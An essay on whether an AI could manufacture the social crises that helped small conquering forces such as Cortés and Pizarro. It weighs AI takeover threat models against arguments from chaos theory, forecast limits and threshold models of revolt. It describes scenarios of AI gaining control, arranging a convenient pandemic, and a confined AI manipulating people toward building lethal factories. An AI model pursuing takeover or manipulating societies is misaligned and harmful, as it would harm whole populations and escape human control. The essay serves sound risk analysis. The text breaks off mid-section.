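# Could an AI engineer a political crisis? The limits on predicting and steering societies

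## Could an AI create the crises that conquerors were lucky to find?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains lasting control over human societies against the wishes of the people in them. The usual worry is about a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Writers disagree about how large an advantage such a system would need. Some think it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. Others think a modest advantage could be enough, because small forces have taken over large societies before. Their favourite examples are the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. The Spaniards were skilled, but they were also lucky that the people they conquered were already fighting each other and were weakened by disease. An AI that could create such conditions would not have to rely on finding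 them.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. On the way to its capital, Tenochtitlán, he gained allies who resented Aztec rule. Smallpox spread through the country during the war. By the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war between two brothers. He ambushed the winner just after the victory and ruled through him for months.

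In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) tells both stories and adds a third. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. He had help from local allies, but not from plague or civil war. Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian, and he took the stories from Wikipedia, so the figures are only as reliable as its articles.

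He infers only that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place at the start and quarrels within its own ranks. Its technology and cunning have to be better than the defenders', but not much better. He thinks the cunning came mostly from experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had attempted such conquests before and the people they attacked had not. An AI might get the same benefit from intelligence. It also would not need an army of robots. He imagines a conflict between humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the advised side wins and the advisers end up in charge. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next fight.

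### The exchange about disarray

Matthew Barnett objected in the essay's comments that disease, not technology or strategy, was the main cause of the American conquests. He cited Jared Diamond's account of Peru, in which smallpox spread overland from Spanish settlers further north, killed the Inca emperor and most of his court around 1526, and then killed the heir, setting off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett also noted that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. He attributed this to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases.

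Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that if a force with a small advantage can take a region 10,000 times its size, and disease cut the strength of Native Americans by 90%, the corrected figure is 1,000 times, which is still alarming. Barnett did not accept that strength falls in proportion to population. He argued that a people that has lost nine in ten of its members has also lost its chain of command, and he doubted that it could still be called a civilization. Another reader suggested that on Barnett's view the loss of power might be 99.9% or more. By the same calculation, the opponent would then be at most ten times the conqueror's size, which would make the conquest much less surprising.

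Barnett then concluded that the thesis had become a claim that a well-coordinated and slightly more advanced group can take control of a civilization in complete disarray. He found this reasonable but not very informative about AI, because nobody had shown that AI would emerge in such a world. If something else had already wrecked the society, he thought that cause deserved the attention.

Kokotajlo made a concession by adding a caveat to the essay, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". This amounts to a disarray condition, the premise that a small force can conquer a society only if that society is already divided or in crisis. He did not think this weakened his argument much. Cortés and Pizarro needed local factions willing to join an outsider against the ruling power, and ordinary civil wars, rebellions and wars between great powers produce such factions often enough. He also took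 up Barnett's suggestion about pandemics, remarking that an AI might easily arrange a convenient one at about the time it made its move. He gave no argument for this one-sentence remark, but it matters to the dispute because, if he is right, an AI could create the disarray it needs instead of having to find it.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the caveat, saying that three long history books had persuaded him his original claims were correct. He had already made part of his case in the thread. As he understood the history, smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and allied with the city of Tlaxcala, and people treated Cortés much the same way before the disease as after it.

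The withdrawal settles less than it seems to, because "disarray" can mean two things. It can mean an acute crisis, such as an epidemic or a war of succession, which describes Peru well, Mexico only partly, and the Indian Ocean ports hardly at all. It can also mean standing division, where some groups already hate the ruling power. All three conquests had that, and Kokotajlo's own explanation depends on it. A commenter on his talk, citing the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, added that mutually hostile native peoples were looking for allies against each other. Kokotajlo also brought up Japan, which faced a large technological gap in the 1850s but kept its independence, and he allowed that its greater unity may have been one of the main reasons.

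The disarray condition is a real constraint, but only if it requires an acute crisis. If standing division is enough, the condition is very easy to meet, and an AI would seldom need to create a crisis. Three cases picked by one writer are not enough to settle which is right. A reader, quoting a military historian, raised a third possibility, that horses, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations would each probably have given almost any Old World farming society an overwhelming advantage. In that case neither kind of disarray was necessary, but the conquests would also no longer be evidence about what a *modest* advantage can do.

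### The argument against manufactured luck

Suppose, then, that an acute crisis is necessary or at least a great help. The case against an AI producing one combines claims that different writers have made separately. Its steps are listed below, each with the section that tests it.

1. A small force can conquer a society only if that society is already divided or in crisis. (The history above is the main evidence. The resilience of modern states and the record of covert action also matter, but they are separate empirical questions.)
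2. A crisis is useful to the conqueror only if it is of the right kind and comes at the right time. (See "Causing any crisis compared with causing a particular one", which also asks how useful an unchosen crisis would be.)
3. To produce such a crisis, one must predict how people will respond. (See "Steering by feedback instead of long forecasts", which also considers an AI that waits for a crisis instead of causing one.)
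4. Prediction of that kind has a low ceiling, however able the predictor. (See the five sections from "Chaos and the limit on how far ahead anyone can see" to "Whether AI forecasters have passed the human limit".)
5. Therefore greater intelligence cannot supply the luck that Cortés and Pizarro had. (See "Whether either side's claim can be tested" and "What the evidence supports".)

People's behavior is hard to predict because they respond to each other and to the prediction itself. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that political prediction will therefore remain less accurate than weather forecasting. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, but governments and firms watch each other's moves and adjust. This is a reason to expect difficulty, but it does not by itself establish how accurate political prediction could become.

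Boaz Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, come closer to arguing for a low one. They grant that an AI could be far better than any human in many fields and could make long-term plans, but they argue that its advantage shrinks as the plans get longer. They call large systems of interacting people "chaotic", meaning loosely that small differences at the start grow until nobody can forecast the outcome. Beyond some point, they argue, a sophisticated model predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb, and extra intelligence doesn't help.

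Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if long-range decisions depended mainly on raw information processing, top leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, which they don't. This seems the weaker part of their case, partly because the test compares people only with other people. The scores show that becoming a top leader depends on more than test ability, but not what a system far outside the human range could do.

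Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable version of the low-ceiling argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think people are already close to the best that anyone could do at both. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, counts both predictions among those that events have falsified or soon will.

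Even if there is a low ceiling on how accurately anyone can predict political reactions, that would rule out engineering a crisis only if the ceiling were too low for the task. Someone who misjudges four political reactions in ten might still do a lot of damage, depending on what he is trying to do and how many attempts he gets.

### What the would-be instigator has to do

Predicting a system means saying where it will go, while steering it means acting so that it ends up in a state you have chosen, whether or not you forecast the path. Cortés steered with very little prediction. He had heard rumours of a rich empire but knew little about its politics or tactics, and in 1519 he could not have predicted the sequence of battles, alliances and escapes that followed. He learned who hated whom as he went, and two years later he ruled the place. An astronomer, by contrast, can predict an eclipse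 but can't change it. So the step from "nobody could forecast this" to "nobody could bring this about" needs its own argument, which premise 3 has to supply.

It also matters whether the aim is coarse destabilization or a targeted outcome. Coarse destabilization means raising the chance of some serious disorder without choosing its form, date or winner. Smallpox did this by accident when it reached the Inca court. Nobody chose that it would kill both the emperor and his heir, that two surviving sons would fight, or that their war would end just as Pizarro arrived. A targeted outcome would be that particular war, at a time and with a result that suited the Spaniards. Under Premise 2, the conqueror needs something like a targeted outcome. Kokotajlo's remark about a convenient pandemic doesn't distinguish between the two aims, although a pandemic that is easy to start might still be hard to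 make convenient.

Kokotajlo claims in the essay that conquest by a small force is "occasionally possible", though in the comments he once slipped into saying that small groups can sometimes do it "reliably". Cortés's success supports only the first claim. His men had to fight their way out of Tenochtitlán in 1520 with heavy losses, and Kokotajlo said the expedition came close to destruction several times. Asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved or died in some other way.

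A plan can be possible but unlikely to succeed. If it needs five things to go right, and each independently has an 80% chance, the whole plan works about 33% of the time (0.8^5). The argument above is best read as denying that an AI could reliably engineer a crisis, so one lucky success would not refute it. But an instigator who could fail repeatedly with few consequences would not need a reliable plan.

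### Scoring a forecast

Talk of a "low ceiling" is hard to assess without a scale. The usual one for forecasts of political events is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probabilities someone stated and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a coup that then takes place, and a 30% chance to a civil war that does not:

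Squared gaps: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25, so 0.065 is good, but two questions are far too few to tell skill from luck.

The scale also lets us put a number on the ceiling. If all the information anyone could get justifies a probability of 70% for each of a large set of possible revolts, the best available forecast for each is 70%. That forecast will be off by 0.3 in the seven cases out of ten where the revolt happens and by 0.7 in the other three, so its average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is the irreducible error, which remains however able the forecaster is. If the best people score 0.22 on the same questions, the headroom, meaning the gap between the best human performance and the best possible one, is only 0.01.

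In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor predict almost no headroom in geopolitical forecasting. But the floor of 0.21 applies only to a given set of information. An AI that learned things about the would-be rebels that no human forecaster could find out would face a different floor, possibly a much lower one.

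## Chaos and the limit on how far ahead anyone can see

Chaos theory gives the most exact support for the claim that politics can't be predicted well, however able the predictor. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Nobody can measure that state perfectly, so the measurement error grows too, and detailed forecasts fail after a finite time. This can happen even in a system that follows simple rules and has no randomness.

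### The forecast horizon

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the present is off by a small amount d. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is roughly

error(t) = d · exp(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Let D be the error at which the forecast stops being useful. For weather, that might be the point where a detailed forecast does no better than the historical average for the date. Setting the error equal to D gives the time T at which this happens:

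d · exp(λT) = D, so T = (1/λ) · ln(D/d)

T is the forecast horizon. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive the same formula in *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics, and point out that T depends mostly on λ and only very weakly on d and D.

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. Halving the starting error extends the horizon by one doubling time, which is the time an error takes to double. If errors double every day and the forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times the starting one, the horizon is about 10 days. Measuring the present 1,000 times more accurately extends it to about 20 days, and reaching 30 takes measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones.

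Some systems are worse than this. In turbulent fluids, small errors grow faster than large ones, and *Predictability in the large* puts the growth rate at A/δ² for an error of size δ, where A is a constant. The error then changes at a rate of A/δ, so its square rises steadily and the horizon works out as

T = (D² − d²) / 2A

As d shrinks towards zero, T approaches a limit of D²/2A, so beyond some point better instruments barely increase T. The evidence for this law comes from simplified simulations, though, and *Predictability in the large* warns that the law would be very hard to observe in experimental data.

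Other features of a system can stay predictable for longer than λ suggests. When a system has both fast and slow processes, λ usually describes the fast ones. Large, slowly changing quantities can be predicted further ahead, as *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* shows with two model systems. For example, the height of a river can usually be predicted a day ahead, even though the eddies behind a bridge pier become unpredictable within seconds.

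### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) analyzes a game simple enough to calculate by hand. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with radius R = 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, and the difference is at least d/R. Reflection doubles that difference, so they leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least 2Ld/R, which with these measurements is 5d. The same thing happens at every bounce:

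error after N bounces ≥ 5ᴺ · d

If two balls start 10⁻¹⁰ m apart, about the size of an atom, and the gap grows fivefold with each bounce, then after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk dead centre, the other misses it completely.

In this game λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/ln 5, or about four bounces. Reducing the error from a tenth of a millimetre to the size of an atom, a millionfold improvement, adds fewer than nine bounces.

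Heninger treats the width of an atom as the smallest possible uncertainty in the ball's position, because quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to fix position and velocity with unlimited precision at the same time. He probably overestimates this limit, since the quantum limit for something as heavy as a steel ball is far smaller than an atom. But even if the true limit were ten million times smaller, the ball would stay predictable for only about ten more bounces. The rules are ordinary geometry that a schoolchild could apply, so there is nothing more for a cleverer player to work out.

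### Superintelligence without omniscience

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that approximate information about a chaotic system gives approximately correct predictions only for a short time, so some tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. This applies even to a superintelligence, which they define as something with any amount of thinking power, memory and computing hardware that is still subject to the laws of physics. Their argument holds even if Pierre-Simon Laplace was right in 1814 that a vast enough intellect, given the position of everything at one instant, would find nothing uncertain, because that intellect would have perfect information.

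A superintelligence might do little better than people at a task either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody could do it well, as with predicting a pinball's path far ahead. Chess is neither that easy nor that hard, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* conflates whether a superintelligence would know everything with whether it would be much more capable than people. He imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious humans, each working at 100 times normal speed. Such an AI would not be omniscient, he argued, but nobody would say it had little room to outperform people. The objection seems right. Chaos limits particular abilities, and anyone who claims that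 it limits a given ability has to show that it does.

Weather is the standard example of such a ceiling, and it also shows why ceilings should be stated cautiously. Heninger and Johnson say that detailed weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days. The conventional limit in principle is about two weeks, which Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace to a 1966 report that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. If errors of every size doubled at that pace, cutting the starting error tenfold would add about 17 days to the forecast range. A later study they cite found that a tenfold cut in today's starting errors would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days in total. One likely reason is that smaller errors grow faster, as in the turbulence law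 above.

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and searched for starting conditions that would make its forecasts match the weather that followed. Across 732 start times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of 61 cases, where they fitted the starting conditions over 32 days, the forecasts retained some skill up to 33 days ahead.

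These are hindcasts, made by someone who already knows the outcome, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time to use them. When they gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, the improvement peaked at only 21%, at four days. Part of the adjustment had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting errors in the description of the atmosphere. Still, the work is a reason not to treat the limit of current methods as a limit set by nature. Even so, the horizon remains short by political standards, given that about six years passed between the death of the Inca emperor and Pizarro's arrival.

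### From chaos to long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman extend the argument from weather to power. They base their claim that sophisticated models lose their edge at long range on meteorology and, more tentatively, on macroeconomic forecasting. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions that a simple rule can answer and "cloud-like" ones that defeat even the best statistics, and to work on those in between. If most questions of long-term strategy are cloud-like, an AI's extra processing power would help little with them.

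Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. Both firms can use AI for short tasks, so the AI-run firm has to win on long-term strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage to be smallest.

Barak and Edelman's evidence is the Swedish data on army entrance tests. Besides the doctors and heads of large firms already mentioned, mayors scored about 0.6 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, lawyers and judges about 0.9, and economists about 1. So people who make longer-range decisions, or decisions involving more people, scored lower than several groups of professionals. Yet the heads of the largest firms earned about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman doubt that firms are simply making a mistake, because with that much money at stake, firms would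 presumably hire cleverer executives if doing so were profitable.

One pattern in the same data fits their account badly. Among chief executives, scores rise with firm size, from about 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 at medium-sized firms and 0.85 at the largest. Running a bigger firm should involve more people and longer plans, so on their account the return to test ability should fall. Perhaps large firms have a better choice of candidates, but then the scores would reflect the job market as well as what the job requires.

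AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion to Heninger's pinball essay, qualifies the argument. Performing well in a chaotic system can still take great skill, because it is hard to find the right rules of thumb and know when to apply them. But chaos reduces the benefit of each additional bit of intelligence. If firms also have to trade intelligence against something like charisma, that alone could produce the Swedish pattern. AI Impacts therefore expects a superintelligence to have a smaller advantage than one might think, though not close to zero, and doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with it effectively.

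In the pinball game, a player whose measurements are accurate to a tenth of a millimetre can follow the ball for about three bounces. A rival with instruments a thousand times better can follow it for about seven. Four more bounces is a small gain for a thousandfold improvement, but it may still be worth having. If the two bet on the fifth bounce, only the rival can predict where the ball will be. Likewise, an AI in a conflict would only need to see further ahead than its opponents, and far enough for its plan.

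### Are societies chaotic?

All this assumes that a society is chaotic in the way a pinball table is, which nobody has shown. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman say they don't mean that real-world systems meet every formal requirement for chaos. This looser usage is reasonable, but the formula and the claim about arbitrary intelligence both come from the formal definition.

Fluids are the best examples of chaos because physicists understand their equations well enough to prove they are chaotic. AI Impacts acknowledges that many other complicated systems seem unpredictable but are hard to prove chaotic. Its paper *Chaos in Humans* (2023) looks for evidence at every scale from molecules upwards, and its section on society is short and openly tentative. The clearest social example is road traffic, which engineers can model as a fluid and whose flow can vary chaotically. Financial markets also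 show some evidence of chaos, but so many things affect prices that it is hard to tell chaos from noise, and traders who discover a pattern tend to destroy it by exploiting it. For politics, AI Impacts reframes the question as whether one person can have a lasting effect on history, which historians still debate.

Noise and chaos make a system unpredictable in different ways. Suppose independent random shocks of a similar size hit a system every day and their effects add up. The typical forecast error after 100 days is only 10 times the error after one day, because the shocks partly cancel out. In a chaotic system whose errors double daily, the first day's error would grow by a factor of 2⁹⁹ over the same period if nothing stopped it. Errors in the noisy system may even stop growing if it tends to return to normal after a shock, as a government department does when an official falls ill.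 But better measurement of the present doesn't help predict the shocks, since they haven't happened yet.

A real society is probably very sensitive to small events in some ways and stable in others. Smallpox at the Inca court looks like a case of extreme sensitivity, since an infection in a few people was followed by a civil war across an empire. But we can't rerun history, and the emperor's sons might have fought even if he had lived. Other social facts are very stable, such as the date of the next American presidential election, which is easier to predict than next month's weather.

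People's behavior may be predictable much further ahead than the activity of their neurons. According to AI Impacts, where networks of neurons behave chaotically, errors typically grow within less than a second, so a perfect copy of someone's brain might stop matching the original almost at once. But we can still predict that most people will go to work tomorrow, because habits change much more slowly than the firing of neurons, as do political loyalties.

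To apply a horizon formula to politics, someone would have to define an error of size d in the description of a country and measure how fast such errors grow. Nobody seems to have done this in a way that gives λ a value. The mathematics also assumes that the forecaster is outside the system. Boffetta and colleagues make this assumption explicitly to avoid the problem of self-prediction, but it doesn't hold for a political forecaster who publishes or acts on his forecasts. The low ceiling on political prediction may well be real, but its value has to come from the record of actual forecasts rather than from chaos theory.

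Even a system that is chaotic in the strict sense can allow statistical forecasts when detailed ones are impossible. No one can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but we can safely predict that July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that in fairly simple chaotic systems the statistics are reliably predictable even when individual events aren't, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting those statistics.

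They add two exceptions that could easily apply to politics. A system can be non-stationary, meaning that its statistics change unpredictably over time. The rate of coups during the Cold War, for example, might be a poor guide to the rate in this decade. A system can also be multistable, meaning that it can settle into different patterns depending on how it starts. Of two similar countries, one might settle into lasting peace and the other into repeated civil war.

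Where a society's statistical patterns hold, knowing them may be enough to make instability more likely. People have likewise made heatwaves more frequent by warming the climate, though they can't forecast any one heatwave a year ahead. A targeted outcome would require more detailed knowledge, because it depends on which faction breaks away, when it does so and who benefits.

### Does the argument prove too much?

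A common reply to arguments from chaos is that they would also rule out human planning. The argument, in outline, is that a superintelligence can't carry out ambitious plans because plans need predictions, chaotic systems are everywhere, and nobody can predict a chaotic system for long. These premises apply equally to people, so the same reasoning would imply that the Moon landings were impossible.

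Heninger anticipated this objection and answered it for pinball, which some people play much better than others. He explains that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, and repeat. He thinks this confirms that chaos limits skill, because players improve by working where the machine is predictable.

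In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader complained that Heninger had proved something about an idealized ball with no player and then drawn a conclusion about players. A reviewer of the post accepted the mathematics but didn't think the conclusion followed, and quoted the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by tiredness. If so, being unable to predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces hardly limits the score.

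The critics are right about one important step. Heninger claims that a player who can't foresee the ball's path has no way to plan for consistently good results. His own professionals are a counterexample. They perform very consistently on a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict in full, because they need to predict only the part they use. (A player can also keep correcting the ball's path as it moves, which is a separate way round the horizon and belongs with steering by feedback.)

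But the reply doesn't show that an AI would have much room to do better than people in politics. A defender of the low ceiling can say that people have already found most of what is predictable, and that the rest is noise. This weaker claim is consistent with the Moon landings, but it is very hard to establish in general because it has to account for discoveries people have yet to make. Weather simulations improved for decades while the atmosphere stayed just as chaotic, so anyone who had said the early ones were close to the ceiling would have been wrong.

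A more useful question is whether politics has the equivalent of pinball ramps, actions that have much the same result across a wide range of circumstances. Cortés arguably found one when he offered an alliance to peoples who resented Aztec rule. He needed to predict only that enough of them would prefer him to the Aztecs, not which cities would accept or how each battle would go.

### Which plans fail and which don't

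Chaos rules out one kind of plan that appears in stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes a confined AI that makes a remark to the person it is talking to. The remark leads him to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, which starts a series of events that no human could follow and that ends in the construction of factories capable of killing everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of argument ridiculous, because the chain will at some point run into something inherently unpredictable. More intelligence does not fix such a plan. If each step multiplies the error left by the one before, the planner can no more choose the outcome than someone can choose where a pinball will be after 50 bounces.

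Pizarro was lucky that the Incas had just fought a civil war when he arrived. Someone who set out in 1519 to arrange that war would have had to control every step from the first infections to the end of the war 13 years later. Even a planner who knew far more about the Incas than Pizarro did could not have counted on doing so.

A plan can work despite chaos if it is short enough to finish within the prediction horizon. An ambush like Pizarro's takes hours, and he could see much of the situation before he began. A plan can also be robust, meaning that it works in most of the ways things might turn out. Farmers who can't predict the summer's rain can plant a crop that tolerates drought. Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that a capable AI planner would likewise choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

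Robustness also has drawbacks. The drought-tolerant crop may yield less in a good year, and an instigator who will accept many crises has less say over which one he gets. He also has to know that the plan works in most circumstances, and he can't learn that from the mathematics of chaos. The conquistadors learned it largely from earlier conquests. An AI would need a comparable source of knowledge about how large numbers of people respond when a government begins to look weak.

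## Hidden loyalties and chain reactions in revolts

When a government begins to look weak, what people do depends largely on what they expect everyone else to do. A clerk who would march in a crowd of 50,000 may stay at home if he would be one of 50, because the police can arrest 50 people. Revolts are hard to foresee partly because people hide what they want when it is dangerous to show it. But even if nobody hid anything, a crowd could be hard to predict, because a small difference between two crowds can mean that one revolts and the other does nothing.

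### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) built a simple model of such decisions. Each person has a threshold, the number of others he must see rioting before he joins. A hothead with a threshold of 0 will riot alone. A cautious man might have a threshold of 80, since the risk of arrest falls as the riot grows.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first.

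The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, a difference no ordinary survey would detect. Yet Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

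r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The result depends on the whole shape of F, so knowing the average isn't enough. This differs from the exponential growth of errors in a chaotic system, where better measurement at least gives a somewhat longer forecast. Here one small mistake about one person can make the forecast wrong by 99 rioters.

The first crowd is a special case because each person's threshold is only just met. If the person with a threshold of 50 had a threshold of 51 instead, the riot would stop at 50 people. Granovetter also tried a more natural crowd, in which thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2.

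Away from that jump, the crowd is easy to predict. The formula gives about one rioter when the standard deviation is 10 and practically the whole crowd when it is 20, so a rough survey would be enough in either case. The model therefore implies that crowds are unpredictable when they are close to a tipping point, and that outsiders can't easily tell which crowds are.

The model also assumes that people react to what they see without agreeing on anything beforehand. In the second crowd, two people have a threshold of 2. If they trusted each other enough to act together, each would see two other rioters, and the riot would grow to 100 people. When Granovetter's colleagues ran simulations in which people gave extra weight to what their friends did, the crowd that should have produced 100 rioters most often produced one. A forecaster therefore needs to know who trusts whom as well as who is angry.

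Even perfect knowledge of a city's population might not be enough to predict whether a crowd will riot. Suppose 1% of its people have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on, and each crowd is a random sample of 100 people. Granovetter calculates a 37% chance that the crowd contains no one willing to start, and a further 14% chance that it contains exactly one such person and nobody willing to follow him. So 51% of crowds end with at most one rioter. A forecaster who knew the city's thresholds exactly, but not who would turn up, could do no better than give that outcome a 51% chance each time. His expected Brier score would be 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25, the same as if he always answered 50%.

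### What people hide

Granovetter's model takes thresholds as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why many people might be ready to turn against a government without anyone noticing. He attributes this to preference falsification, which means publicly supporting something you privately oppose. In his model, people don't expect their own choice to decide the outcome, so they weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of lying. A side becomes more attractive to join as more people support it. Those who hate the government most switch first, and each switch makes the next one safer.

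Kuran illustrates this with a government that everyone publicly supports. In one version, the opposition would need to seem to have 50% support before people began to switch in earnest, and its support would then rise to 80%. In another, it would need to seem to have only 20%, and everyone would end up joining. He measures a society's revolutionary potential by subtracting the push required from the size of the shift that would follow, as a share of the largest possible shift:

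First society: 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

Second society: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Kuran also describes a third society, in which no change in expectations, however large, could start a revolution. All three look the same from outside because the opposition has no public support in any of them. His numbers are illustrations, and he doesn't measure the revolutionary potential of any real country.

He cites cases in which people with excellent information and a great deal to lose failed to foresee a revolution. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came to Russia. Three days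 before the Tsar fell, the British ambassador reported, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious."

Kuran chose these cases because they were surprises, so we can't use them to estimate how often revolutions surprise people. But opposition leaders such as Lenin and Khomeini were surprised too, which suggests that the difficulty wasn't only that governments were out of touch.

Kuran later applied the same idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989, in *Now out of never*. He argued that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled one another, and even themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Governments that most people privately despised therefore looked invincible. On his account, this concealment kept the regimes stable but also made their collapse sudden, because opposition grew explosively once enough people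 lost their fear of speaking openly.

This explanation is persuasive but difficult to test. Much of the evidence about what people privately thought comes from what they said afterwards. For example, Kuran claims that many people who joined the Shah's new party resented having to, but he relies on accounts from after the Iranian revolution, when it was dangerous to have been a loyal supporter of the Shah. Kuran himself argues that people who join a winning movement late tend to present themselves as long-standing opponents of the old order. If so, preference falsification will make hidden opposition look larger in hindsight than it was. Some people may have had no strong view until the government began to weaken.

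### Facts that are hidden and facts that don't exist yet

A hidden fact is one that somebody could in principle discover now, such as an army officer's private contempt for his president. But whether the officer will refuse an order next month isn't settled yet. It may depend on what the order is, who gives it and whether his friends have already refused.

The uprising in Petrograd in February 1917 depended on several circumstances coinciding. According to Kuran, on the day it began people were queuing because of rumours of a food shortage, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, off-duty soldiers were looking for distraction, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. The garrison's experienced regiments were away at the front, and their replacements lost discipline when they met the crowds. Some of this could be known beforehand, such as the date of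 Women's Day and the quality of the garrison. But no survey of loyalties in January could have established that all these people would be in the streets together on 23 February.

People may not know their own thresholds either. Someone who has never faced a line of soldiers can only guess whether he would run. Granovetter says that a person's threshold depends on the situation and can differ from one riot to the next, and that thresholds are hard to measure with confidence before people act.

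A person who doesn't know his own threshold can't tell a pollster what it is, but someone else might still be able to predict what he will do. A doctor can often predict a patient's reaction to a drug better than the patient can, because she has seen how similar patients reacted. An AI might likewise learn from the behaviour of people in comparable situations. The person's reaction is unsettled only to the extent that it depends on events that haven't happened yet, including the choices of others who are just as unsure.

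### Eight histories of the same songs

We can't rerun the Russian Revolution to see how often the Tsar falls, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something similar with pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

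The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs, started with zero downloads and drew people from the same population. If quality decided success, the same songs should have been the most popular in every world.

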